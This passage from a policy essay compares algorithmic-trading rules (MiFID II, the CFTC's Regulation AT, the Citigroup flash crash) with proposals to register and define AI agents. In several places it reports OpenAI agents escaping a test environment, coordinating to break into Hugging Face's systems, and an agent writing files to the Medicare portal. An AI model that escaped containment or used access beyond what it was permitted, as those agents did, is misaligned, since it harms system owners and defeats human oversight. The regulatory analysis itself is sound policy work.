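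The problem would be worse for AI agents. A trading firm in Chicago needs an exchange or broker in Europe to give it market access, and either can insist on proof of authorisation. But a company in Chicago can send an AI agent to a European website without anyone's permission.

After three years' experience, ESMA also recommended requiring authorisation for fewer European firms and relying more on the firms that gave them access. It concluded that the burden of authorisation outweighed the benefits for firms that traded only their own money through direct electronic access, because the firm providing the access already had to check their orders. Every respondent agreed.

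### The flash crash of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, seven months after the review, a trader in London made a typing error that made share prices fall sharply across Europe. The trader worked for Citigroup Global Markets Limited, a British subsidiary of the American bank Citigroup. *Final Notice* (2024), the penalty decision by the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes that morning almost minute by minute.

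The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell 349 different shares worth $444 billion. At 8.56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Limits that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of the order, and a second system blocked another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began to sell the shares in small pieces, on a schedule meant to last the rest of the day.

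Automatic controls suspended a further $163 billion while the algorithm was selling. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 9.10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. The bank lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close. Nordic markets fell especially sharply, so the episode became known as the Nordic flash crash.

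Monitoring by staff did little to help. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error because of planned leave. That desk passed on none of the 284 alerts it received. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. This team emailed the desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

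The algorithm worked as instructed. The FCA considered the main fault to be the lack of a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup did limit each order within a basket, but at $2 billion, which was far too high to be useful. FIA had told the CFTC that every trading firm in its survey limited order size in some way, which was also true of Citigroup on the morning of the crash.

Together, the controls still prevented a much larger disaster by blocking or suspending orders worth about $418 billion, or 94 percent of the basket. A person then stopped the rest, but a firm that leaves an AI agent running overnight may have nobody there to do the same.

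### The penalties

Three regulators fined Citigroup companies in May 2024, two years after the crash. The FCA imposed £27.8 million, reduced from £39.7 million because the firm agreed to settle. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, imposed another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case.

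Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt subsidiary just under €13 million for failing to set appropriate trading limits and prevent erroneous orders (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring to the London company but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*, 2024).

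The PRA found that the failings in Citigroup's controls had lasted from April 2018 until the end of May 2022, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. They began within months of MiFID II taking effect. Britain kept the rules on algorithmic trading when it left the EU. RTS 6 requires firms to review their systems every year, but four years of compulsory reviews had not led Citigroup to put a limit on the basket.

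As with Knight Capital, nobody had to search for the firm responsible. Citigroup was a well-known bank that regulators had authorised long before, so notification added nothing on the day. The duty to have effective controls mattered more, because it gave regulators clear grounds to fine the bank without proving that anyone had meant to disrupt the market. Even that duty was not essential in Britain, where the FCA also relied on two general principles that require firms to act with skill and care and to manage their risks.

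Many of the firms that run AI agents have no regulator that already knows them and no general duty of this sort, so notification would give a regulator more new information about them than it did about Citigroup. It would improve their controls only if the law also set a standard for those controls and someone checked them.

### The joint exercise and the 2026 briefing

After the crash, ESMA and the national regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of firms. They followed up in 2024 with a larger exercise, a common supervisory action. ESMA (2024) said it would examine how firms set their limits, who oversaw them, and what happened when a firm outsourced its trading to a non-EU country.

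The results, published in July 2025, showed that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). The published summary did not specify how many firms fell short or by how much. The findings still weaken the favourable verdict of 2021, because this time regulators examined the controls themselves instead of relying mainly on the industry's opinion of the rules.

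On 26 February 2026 ESMA issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to guide regulators and firms. The briefing traces its section on pre-trade controls to the Nordic crash and the joint exercise. According to ESMA (2026), national regulators had also come to supervise testing, governance and outsourcing in different ways, and the briefing was meant to make their approaches more consistent. It also explains what counts as an algorithm, which still needed clarifying eight years after the rules took effect.

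Several of ESMA's recommendations would have applied directly to the events of May 2022. ESMA distinguishes a "soft block", which warns a trader, from a "hard block", which stops the order. A limit that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block require a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order details. It also recommends that firms check the size of the whole order as well as the smaller pieces an algorithm divides it into, since each piece can look harmless when the total is far too large.

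But the briefing sets no numerical limits. Firms still choose their own, based on the markets they trade in and the risks they are willing to run. Americans for Financial Reform had criticized the CFTC's proposal for the same reason. A regulator could hardly set one limit for every share and every firm, so the alternative is to examine the limits firms choose, which takes staff and expertise. The briefing is also non-binding, and national regulators can ignore it without explaining why.

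The guidance came almost four years after the crash. Trading technology had changed by then, but people could still type a number into the wrong box, so the advice was still useful. Guidance on AI agents that took as long might describe systems no longer in use.

### The UK review

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that traded their own money, the kind of business that Regulation AT had aimed to register. FCA staff read each firm's latest annual self-assessment and its supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms to discuss particular concerns.

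All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and the self-assessments were better than those in a similar 2018 review. But the firms varied widely in how well they complied, even allowing for differences in size and complexity. Some left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments, including the sections on outsourced technology and on training compliance staff. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who ran them. Most firms kept a full inventory of their algorithms, although some inventories did not record who had permission to operate each one.

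The FCA gave every firm in the review individual feedback. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, it disclosed that it had asked two of them for attestations, which are formal statements from a firm that it has done or will do what the regulator requires. The FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review, but it sent this reply only about a month after publishing the review.

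The European approach helped the FCA conduct this review, because the FCA knew which firms to choose and each already had a written assessment of its own compliance with the same list of duties. The CFTC could not have done the same with unregistered futures traders, because no rule required them to write such an assessment. The FCA's results can't be projected onto the whole industry, however, because it picked only ten firms, of different sizes and types.

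### The missing comparison with the United States

None of this shows whether the EU rules made markets safer. MiFID II applied to firms across the EU from the same day, so there was no similar group of European firms to compare them with. Comparing the number of disruptions before and after 2018 would not settle the question either, because trading volumes and technology also changed. Serious crashes are also rare. If one happened every five years on average, it could take decades to see clearly that a rule had halved their number.

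Listing market disruptions in Europe and in the United States, which never adopted Regulation AT, is not enough to show whether the EU rules worked. American futures markets had trouble, including the flood of Eurodollar messages in 2019 and the collapse of the oil price in April 2020. But the oil price fell when demand for oil collapsed, and it isn't clear that registering traders would have made any difference.

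American markets had rules too. Stockbrokers already had to control their access to exchanges under the SEC rule that Knight broke, and futures exchanges ran their own checks on orders. The EU and the US both required or encouraged automatic limits. The EU also required firms to notify regulators of their algorithmic trading and to test their algorithms in detail, and it gave regulators a right to ask for information about the algorithms. Only the effect of these additions is in question, and it is probably smaller than the effect of the limits.

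Citigroup offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of the American and European rules. The FCA found that the bank's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, while its London desk, under the European rules, still had none nine years later. New York introduced its block nine months after Knight's failure, when the SEC's rule was already in force, so either may have prompted it. One bank's experience cannot establish that the American approach worked better, but it does show that a firm can adopt the right control without a register and fail to adopt it under much more detailed rules.

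A legislature that wants to know whether a register of AI agents works will have to plan in advance how to collect the evidence. It could require companies to report incidents for a year or two before the other duties begin, and then bring those duties in for one group of firms at a time. The EU did neither when it introduced Article 17.

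## Choosing what to register: the firm, the person or the agent

Regulation AT would have put trading firms on a register, and MiFID II makes trading firms notify regulators. Other trading rules apply to the people who design algorithms, or to the algorithms themselves. Anyone drafting a register for AI agents also has to choose between the firm, the person and the agent, and the choice is harder because one company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

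### What trading rules have registered

A list of firms is short and fairly easy to keep up to date. It gives the regulator someone to question and, if necessary, to fine. But a large firm may run hundreds of programs, and its name alone does not show which one caused a problem or who was in charge of it.

In 2016 FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, already required people to register if they traded securities or directly supervised trading. FINRA (2016) proposed adding those "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. The SEC approved the change that year. According to the National Law Review, since 30 January 2017 these people have had to pass the Series 57 exam, a test for securities traders, if the strategy deals in shares or convertible bonds.

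Registration gives these people something to lose, because FINRA can suspend them or bar them from the industry. It also gives investigators a named person to question when a strategy goes wrong. But the exam mainly covers trading rules, so passing it does not show that someone writes reliable software. FINRA's rule also applies only to people who work for its member firms, so it leaves out the staff of outside software suppliers.

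The right people to register would be harder to identify for an AI agent. Hundreds of researchers may have helped to train the underlying model, and none of them is primarily responsible for what it does in a particular job. The person who sets the agent to work may be an office manager who types a paragraph of instructions. It would be excessive to make that manager sit an exam in agent design, but reasonable to make the company name whoever supervises the agent. FINRA's rule covers supervisors too.

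Since January 2018, EU rules have required order records to identify the firm, the algorithm that decided on a trade and the algorithm that carried it out. Firms assign the codes that identify their algorithms. A regulator can use these codes to tell two of a firm's algorithms apart, but it has to ask the firm what each one does.

India went further and made exchanges register algorithms. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's market regulator, covers members of the public who send orders through a broker's API, which connects their software to the broker's. The exchange gives each registered algorithm an identifier, which must appear on every order the algorithm sends. SEBI distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see, from "black box" ones, whose logic the provider keeps secret. Anyone who provides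 a black-box algorithm must also register as a research analyst, a category meant for people who publish investment recommendations. People who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send more than a set number of orders per second.

SEBI (2025) moved the start of the Indian rules from August to October 2025 after brokers and software vendors asked for more time. The rules were then phased in. Brokers who missed the interim deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026, and the rules applied in full from 1 April. The NSE, India's largest stock exchange, sorts algorithms into categories to make registration quicker. By December 2026 the full rules had applied for only eight months, too short a time to judge whether the identifiers help exchanges catch faulty or fraudulent programs.

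### How many strategies does a firm have?

A regulator that lists algorithms or strategies must also be able to count them. RTS 6 requires firms to test each trading strategy before using it, but neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifies where one strategy ends and the next begins. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA warned that firms' counts therefore vary widely. One firm may treat its trading in many instruments on many exchanges as a single strategy, while another may claim to have thousands.

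Supervision is harder when a firm reports too few strategies or too many. If it reports all its trading as a single strategy, one set of tests may have to cover programs that behave quite differently. If it reports thousands, supervisors will struggle to tell the entries apart. Supervisors also need to trace disorderly trading to the strategy that produced it, which is difficult when several algorithms are running at once and each firm defines a strategy differently.

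ESMA defines a strategy as the decision-making logic that one or more algorithms follow on their own to pursue a particular trading objective, such as arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets) or completing a client's order at a good price. Supervisors must also be able to observe the trading behaviour that the strategy produces, test the strategy and distinguish it from the firm's other strategies.

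If a firm uses the same arbitrage logic on 500 shares, this looks like one strategy under ESMA's definition, even if the firm has adjusted the settings for each share. But ESMA accepts that an objective may be specific to one instrument or exchange, so the firm could argue that it has 500 strategies. The definition makes extreme counts harder to defend, but firms and supervisors will still disagree about many cases.

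The same approach would suit an AI agent with a fixed job, such as issuing refunds for a shop, but not a general assistant, because the user supplies a new objective with every request. Someone might ask the assistant to book a flight in the morning and contest a parking fine in the afternoon. If each objective needed its own entry, the register would grow every time anyone used the assistant.

### What the proposals for AI agents would register

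In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed registering the businesses that provide agents. He introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. No further action was known as of early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Warner or a colleague would probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

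Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It covers "custodial user agents", programs that a user authorises to deal with a large online platform, for example to shop or to manage an account. A business that operates or offers such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agents could use the platform's special interface. The agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' instructions and keep records of what they did. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agents broke these duties. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill that Warner later introduced has the same system of provider registration.

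Senator Mark Warner's office promises a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents" in its summary, *AI AGENT Act*, but under the draft a company with 40 agents would make one entry, for itself. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it meets the requirements, and the FTC or an independent certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. For up to six months, an entry might therefore show only that a company had vouched for itself, and consumers could easily mistake it for official approval.

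Warner presented the bill partly as a response to an incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the site's systems. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents in the attack and more than 1,200 on the message board they used to coordinate it. The draft's definition would not have covered these agents, because no user had authorised them to act on a platform. OpenAI might have been on the register because of its consumer products, but investigators would have found nothing there about the test.

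The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of most types of high-risk AI system to register both itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The entry includes the provider's contact details and the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". An agent counts as an AI system like any other, and whether it is high-risk depends largely on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that answers customers' questions usually is not, unless it plays a part in decisions about credit or insurance.

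This makes the database a poor list of agents, since it would include many systems that are not agents and leave out most agents with everyday jobs. An agent's intended purpose also doesn't reliably predict the trouble it may cause. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicine, a task that does not sound dangerous.

Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, would register the agents themselves. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration:

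- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration also gives it a defined legal status, somewhat as incorporation does for a company, and offers legal protections to encourage people to sign up.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee that money will be available to pay claims, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

One incentive to register is limited liability, which caps what the people behind an agent can lose. Courts could remove the cap in some cases, as they can when someone abuses a company's legal status. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk of agents, and thinks the system could sustain itself without government mandates. The weakness is that careful companies are the most likely to register voluntarily. Someone harmed by an agent with only standard registration might also face a cap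 on damages and have no bond to pay them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each linked to an identified person or company. Its definition of an agent includes both a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together, so two copies working as a team could count as three agents. That may be sensible when deciding who is liable for the team's actions, but it would make the number of entries in a register almost meaningless.

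An identifier can also work without a public register. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers attaching one to an agent's requests to websites and other services. Its designers would have to decide which actions carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. The identifier could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the particular copy and the people behind it. If several victims reported a scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. Chan and colleagues treat this as an option that needs more research before it is used.

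### A worked example

Suppose a retailer's staff have built 40 agents on three AI models. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and 10,000 copies of these agents are running at any moment. Twelve agents issue refunds, using the same logic in different languages. The other 28 each do a different job, and four of those jobs are in recruitment and count as high-risk under the AI Act. Nine people lead the design of the agents or supervise them. One night, the French refund agent starts refunding customers who never returned anything.

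| Unit | Entries | What an investigator could learn from the register |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | Which company to contact |
| Responsible person | 9 | Who designed or supervises the agents |
| Model | 3 | Which models the company uses, and which other registered companies use them |
| High-risk system | 4 | The purpose of the recruitment agents, but nothing about refunds |
| Decision logic and objective | 29 | That all the refund agents share the same logic and may share the fault |
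| Configured agent | 40 | What tools and permissions the French refund agent has |
| Running copy | 10,000 at a time | Which copy made each payment, if the payment records carry its identifier |

The figure of 29 comes from counting the 12 refund agents as one. The company could argue that the total is 40 because each language is a separate market, much as a trading firm could argue that each share needs its own strategy.

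Registering every copy would be impractical. If each copy ran for ten minutes and another immediately replaced it, the company would create 1.44 million entries a day, nearly all for copies that had already stopped. Agents can also start other agents to help with a task, and Chan and colleagues note that there is no established way to detect this. After the Hugging Face attack, a list of 700 copies would have been far less useful to investigators than the name of the company and a log of what the copies did.

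The best arrangement is probably to register the company and require it to keep a list of its configured agents, with a named supervisor for each. An identifier on important actions would then let investigators find the company and the agent's entry in its list. European trading rules already work roughly like this. Firms notify the regulator, orders carry algorithm codes, and most of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review kept a full inventory of their algorithms.

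The identifiers would reduce users' privacy. If people use agents to shop, write letters and manage their money, a record of what an agent did also reveals details of its user's life. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each authority only the detail it needs. A statistics office might see totals, while an investigator could ask for a particular user's records after showing a good reason. The retailer's public entry would not need to include customer information.

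The drafter must also decide which company registers, since the retailer may rent its models from one supplier and buy the refund agent from another. In trading, ESMA considers an investment firm fully responsible even when it uses someone else's algorithm. Warner's draft covers any entity that "operates or offers" a custodial user agent, so the seller of an agent and the business running it might both have to register. Two entries for one agent would be tolerable if each named the other company. Otherwise, investigators might contact the seller when only the operator had the logs.

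### Small developers, evasion and stale entries

Warner's draft would place a burden on some very small developers. It covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, but it sets no minimum size for providers, and it expressly counts a user who operates an agent only for themselves as a provider. A student who wrote a program to manage their own account on a shopping site would therefore have to register with the FTC before the program could use the site's special interface. The FTC would also have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so one bug in a free tool with 5,000 users could count as 5,000 violations.

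Supporters can reply that filling in a form is little burden, and that small developers would benefit in return because large platforms would have to admit their agents on fair terms and could not reserve the best access for the platforms' own. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes this as one of the bill's main aims, and traces the idea of approved consumer agents to a bill that Warner first introduced in 2019. The reply is fair about the form, but it doesn't address the fines or the continuing duties. India's rule suggests an easy improvement, a similar exemption to the one it gives people whose own programs send few orders.

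Evasion is a more serious problem. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on websites as the user. Such an agent would not need the special interface that triggers the duty to register. People can also download a model and run an agent on their own computers, where no outside company sees what it does. Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses that rent out computing power could help find large deployments of this kind, but that would not expose someone running a few agents at home.

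A register can still help when some people avoid it. If the law makes it an offence to run an unregistered agent, a prosecutor can bring that charge without proving fraud. Where services can recognise agents, they can also refuse those that lack a valid identifier. But a register would probably do more about accidents than crime. Knight Capital, Citigroup and OpenAI were all established companies with public addresses when their systems went wrong, and companies like them would mostly register if the law required it.

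Entries can also become out of date. A company may change an agent's instructions, tools and underlying model within two weeks. If the retailer changed each of its 40 agents once a week, a public register of agents would need 2,080 updates a year from that company alone. ESMA has warned trading firms that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Small changes to an agent can likewise make its register entry inaccurate if each one seems too minor to report.

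Werbach proposes a registry that software could update automatically. It would run on a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain together. This would reduce the paperwork, but a blockchain only stores what people or programs enter in it and can't check that an agent really has the permissions listed. It would be simpler to limit the public entry to facts that rarely change, such as the company's name and an emergency contact, and to leave the rest in the company's own list. The law would then need to set a deadline for updating that list, which MiFID II failed to do for notifications.

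Even the company's own list may be incomplete. Blycha and colleagues believe most organisations now have staff using agents without approval, and that directors often don't know. The regulator could not learn of those agents from a register, because the company would not know to list them. But a legal duty to keep an accurate list would give directors a strong reason to find out which agents their staff are running.

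## Writing the definition of an autonomous agent

A company that must list its agents has to know which of its programs are agents. In 2013 the CFTC asked whether it should define automated trading systems, and FIA and the exchange operator CME replied that the meaning was self-evident, according to the CFTC's 2015 proposal. The agency wrote definitions anyway. FIA (2016) then reported that its members had tried for many hours to draft a workable definition of "AT Person" and had failed.

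### The two definitions of algorithmic trading

The definitions of algorithmic trading in Regulation AT and MiFID II both start with a program that decides something about an order. They differ on how much a person must do to take the order out of scope, and on whether choosing an exchange counts as a decision. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets out the MiFID II wording.

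| Element | Regulation AT (2015) | MiFID II |
|---|---|---|
| What the program does | Makes any determination about an order, with 11 examples | Automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with five examples |
| What people do | In scope unless a person enters every parameter by hand and no program has any further discretion | In scope if there is "limited or no human intervention" |
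| Programs that only choose an exchange | In scope | Out of scope |
| Other exclusions | Programs that only alert a trader; risk limits on orders entered by hand | Processing that sets no parameter; confirming orders; handling completed trades |

Under MiFID II, a firm and its regulator can argue over how much human intervention counts as "limited". The CFTC's exception left less room for argument because a single parameter set by a program was enough to bring an order into scope. The agency reasoned that the risks of algorithmic trading remain when a person steps in only at certain points.

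But a trader who copied a program's recommendation into the order screen without exercising any judgement would have fallen outside the CFTC's definition. The CFTC asked whether it should also cover orders that a program suggested and a person typed in. FIA objected that many traders use spreadsheets and charting tools to inform their decisions, and that covering them all would "dramatically expand" the rule for little benefit. The CFTC left the definition unchanged in 2016.

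### The dispute over order routers

An order router is a program that sends orders to exchanges. A simple one passes each order along, while a more sophisticated one may choose the exchange or split the order. MiFID II excludes systems that only route orders, and FINRA's rule on registering algorithm designers does not cover a router on its own. The CFTC decided to include routers because it believed they could disrupt a market as badly as other automated systems. It also thought trading firms' systems were so interconnected that exempting routers would complicate the rule and weaken its safeguards.

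Its main example was Knight Capital, whose faulty software was a router. But the router also split customers' orders into smaller ones, and ESMA counts automated splitting as algorithmic trading. The European definition would have covered it too, so the case does not show that a rule needs to include routers that only route orders.

FIA's position was closer to the CFTC's than the dispute suggests. It accepted that a router with any discretion, including over the choice of exchange, should be in scope, which is a broader scope than MiFID II's. It wanted to exempt only routers that pass on orders without deciding anything, and said that many firms use these for customers' orders.

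The strongest objection came from MFA, the hedge funds' association, which thought the definition would cover most registered market participants. Traders typically reach an exchange through an outside vendor's software, supplied by their broker or the exchange. This software may let them drag figures from a spreadsheet into an order, or offer standard tools that aim for the market's average price or reveal only part of a large order at a time. Under the definition, a fund manager who personally decided on a purchase and then used one of these tools would have been trading by algorithm. MFA calculated that if half of all registered trading advisors and fund operators used such tools, at least 1,270 of them would become AT Persons, whereas the CFTC had expected 420 AT Persons of all kinds.

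MFA suggested covering only registered firms that developed and operated their own systems. AMG, which represents asset managers, wanted to limit the definition to systems that generate an order's essential terms. MFA's version would work badly for AI agents, because most companies rent their models and many buy complete agents. A retailer could avoid the rule by buying its refund agent from a supplier.

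In its 2016 revision, the CFTC kept routers in the definition, saying it had seen "no persuasive evidence" that they were less risky than other systems. It addressed the complaint about ordinary users by adding a minimum trading volume, without narrowing the definition.

### Why direct electronic access failed as a filter

Under the CFTC's 2015 proposal, unregistered firms would have had to register only if they traded through direct electronic access, a condition the CFTC relied on to keep the number of new registrants to about 100. The CFTC defined direct electronic access as sending an order electronically to an exchange without the order first being routed through a separate clearing member, a firm that guarantees trades at the clearing house. "Routed" referred to the physical path of the order.

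An order's path was often hard to describe. If an order passed through software that a vendor owned and ran, but in which the broker set the limits, it was unclear whether it had gone "through" the broker. According to the CFTC's summary of the comments, CME warned that the definition might cover nobody, since existing rules already required clearing members to control customers' automated orders. CME also warned that it could cover thousands of firms if orders sent through vendors' software counted as direct. DSG recorded a related worry from trade groups for the grain, gas and energy industries, some of whose members used futures to protect themselves against price changes and had bought direct access only to keep up with a faster market.

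The 2016 version treated every electronic order as direct electronic access unless a person with no ties to the broker gave the order to the broker by speech or in writing, and the broker then sent it to the exchange. Emails and chat messages qualified for this exception if a person had written them. The CFTC chose not to name types of connection, such as an exchange's API, because new technology would make the list out of date. FIA had proposed a definition that mentioned the API.

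The new wording would have gone out of date more slowly, but it covered nearly all electronic trading, so it could no longer serve as a filter. The minimum trading volume became the filter instead.

MiFID II defines direct electronic access as an arrangement in which a member of an exchange permits someone else to use its trading code to send orders directly to the exchange, whether or not those orders pass through the member's own systems. A definition based on permission is a better model for AI agents, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password is using the customer's permission whether it works through a browser, an API or a future interface.

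### When a person approves the order

In its 2026 briefing, ESMA took the view that if a program determined an order's parameters, the rules apply even when a trader must approve the order before it goes to the exchange. Many firms require such approval, and ESMA noted that some may argue it takes them outside the rules. In ESMA's reading, an order is out of scope only if a person determined all of its parameters. A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity is also out of scope, provided that no algorithm then carries out the trade.

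ESMA clarified what counts as an algorithm out of concern that firms without a shared definition "may under-report" their systems and fail to test or control them. It did not claim to have found firms doing this.

FIA argued in 2016 that a person who can refuse or change an order filters out harmful trades, so orders handled by such a person should not count as algorithmic trading. This is reasonable if the person has time to think and sees only a few orders. But the Citigroup trader behind the 2022 flash crash overrode every warning that could be overridden. Approval is a useful control but a poor basis for an exemption, because a regulator cannot tell from the rule whether people read what they approve.

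ESMA's interpretation fits awkwardly with the law's wording, which refers to "limited or no human intervention". Clicking a button is certainly limited intervention. A trader who spends ten minutes checking an order has arguably done more than that, but ESMA would still put the order in scope if a program had set the price. The briefing is not binding, and a court might give those words more weight.

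The reading is also very broad. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. This breadth is tolerable in the EU because algorithmic trading does not by itself require authorisation. The same definition would cause far more trouble in a law that required everyone it covered to hold a licence.

### How bills and researchers define AI agents

The summary of the AI AGENT Act from the Office of Senator Mark Warner describes an agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings and make decisions "with minimal human oversight" in pursuit of a goal. The agent may act autonomously or follow preset rules. As a legal definition, this would be too broad because it would include a thermostat, which follows preset rules to reach a goal with hardly any oversight. It would also be too narrow because a company could argue that its agent was exempt if an employee approved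 each action, the same argument that ESMA had to reject. The discussion draft avoids some of these problems by covering only agents that deal with large platforms for a user.

A California bill, SB 1106, defines "agentic artificial intelligence" in more technical terms. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the definition excludes a system that can respond only to a user's direct instructions and has neither "network egress" (the ability to send data to other computers) nor "shell access" (the ability to run commands on the computer itself). The bill would have the state's Office of Emergency Services consider agentic AI in its risk analysis.

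An inspector can check whether a program has these capabilities without judging how attentive its user is. But many ordinary chatbots now search the web, which involves sending data out, so they could lose the exclusion even if they only answer questions. A better definition would distinguish looking something up from changing something, although the two are not always easy to separate. For example, the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was looking for information but ended up writing files to the server.

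Researchers more often divide agents into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, based on the user's role. In order of increasing agent autonomy, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent whose user only approves its actions is at the second-highest level, which supports ESMA's refusal to treat approval as an exemption. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability.

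That choice can change quickly. If a shopping agent has a setting to stop asking for permission, a user can go from approver to observer with one click. A law that applied only to the fifth level would cover the agent only some of the time, and the company that built it might not know when.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead defines levels by how much autonomy an organisation allows and is willing to answer for. At the third of its five levels, people supervise the agent and can interrupt it and reverse its actions, while at the fifth they only set policies. These levels are useful for managing agents inside a company, but a legal definition should not depend on them, because the company would be choosing its own legal status. An agent may also do things nobody permitted, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

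Autonomy is also hard to measure from outside. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria in use, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, which show how well an agent performs, not how independently it acts. It also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so a law limited to them might not apply to any existing agent.

### Five cases

The trading definitions can be tried on AI agents by replacing two terms. An "order" becomes an action that affects something outside the conversation, such as sending a message, making a payment or running a command. The "parameters" become the details of that action, such as the recipient, wording, price or timing.

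| Case | Regulation AT | MiFID II, read literally | MiFID II, as ESMA reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests a hotel and the user books it | Out | Out | Out |
| An agent drafts an email and sends it once the user approves | In | Unclear | In |
| An agent chooses a product and buys it after the user clicks | In | Probably in | In |
| An agent writes and runs code overnight | In | In | In |
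| An agent directs other agents | In | In, unless it only passes tasks on | In, unless it only passes tasks on |

The chatbot is out of scope because the user makes the booking and enters the details. Bad advice can do harm, but a register is right to exclude the chatbot because it cannot act on its advice. The CFTC's idea of covering suggestions that people enter by hand would have brought it into scope, along with almost every other chatbot.

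The email is the hardest case for MiFID II's literal wording, because the user's intervention can range from rewriting half the draft to approving it unread. The same program would be in scope for one message and out of scope for the next, and the company could not know in advance. Regulation AT clearly puts the agent in scope, but for the poor reason that the user did not enter every detail by hand. By that test, an email program that completed a single word would also be in scope, while the agent would be out of scope if the user retyped the whole draft without reading it.

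Whether an agent that handles a purchase is in scope depends on what the user has already decided. Suppose the user asks for printer paper at under $40 and the agent picks the brand, seller and quantity. Under ESMA's approach, the agent is in scope even if the user clicks "buy", because the agent made those choices. If the user had specified the exact product, seller, price and quantity, and the agent only submitted the form, it would be doing what MiFID II calls processing and would be out of scope.

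The overnight coder is in scope on every reading, since nobody is there to intervene. A definition based on a type of connection would still miss it, because the coder might do all its damage on the company's own computers and never contact an outside service.

An exclusion for routing works poorly for an agent that directs other agents. Suppose such an agent receives a request to cut a company's cloud computing bill and forwards it to one of several specialist agents. Like a simple router, it writes no command and sets no price, but its choice of specialist may be the most important decision in the task, because one specialist may only be able to write reports while another can delete servers. The choice of exchange rarely matters that much to a trade. Regulation AT handles this case better because it covers any determination about an order, including where to send it.

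Responsibility is also harder to assign when different companies run the agents. Under ESMA's guidance on chains of trading firms, a firm that executes an order is engaged in algorithmic trading even if another firm's algorithm generated the order. If both firms trade by algorithm, both must comply. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it only for outsourced trading. For AI agents, it would be a mistake to make only the last company in the chain responsible, because the company that deleted the servers might have had no way of knowing that the instruction came from another program's misunderstanding.

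### A workable definition

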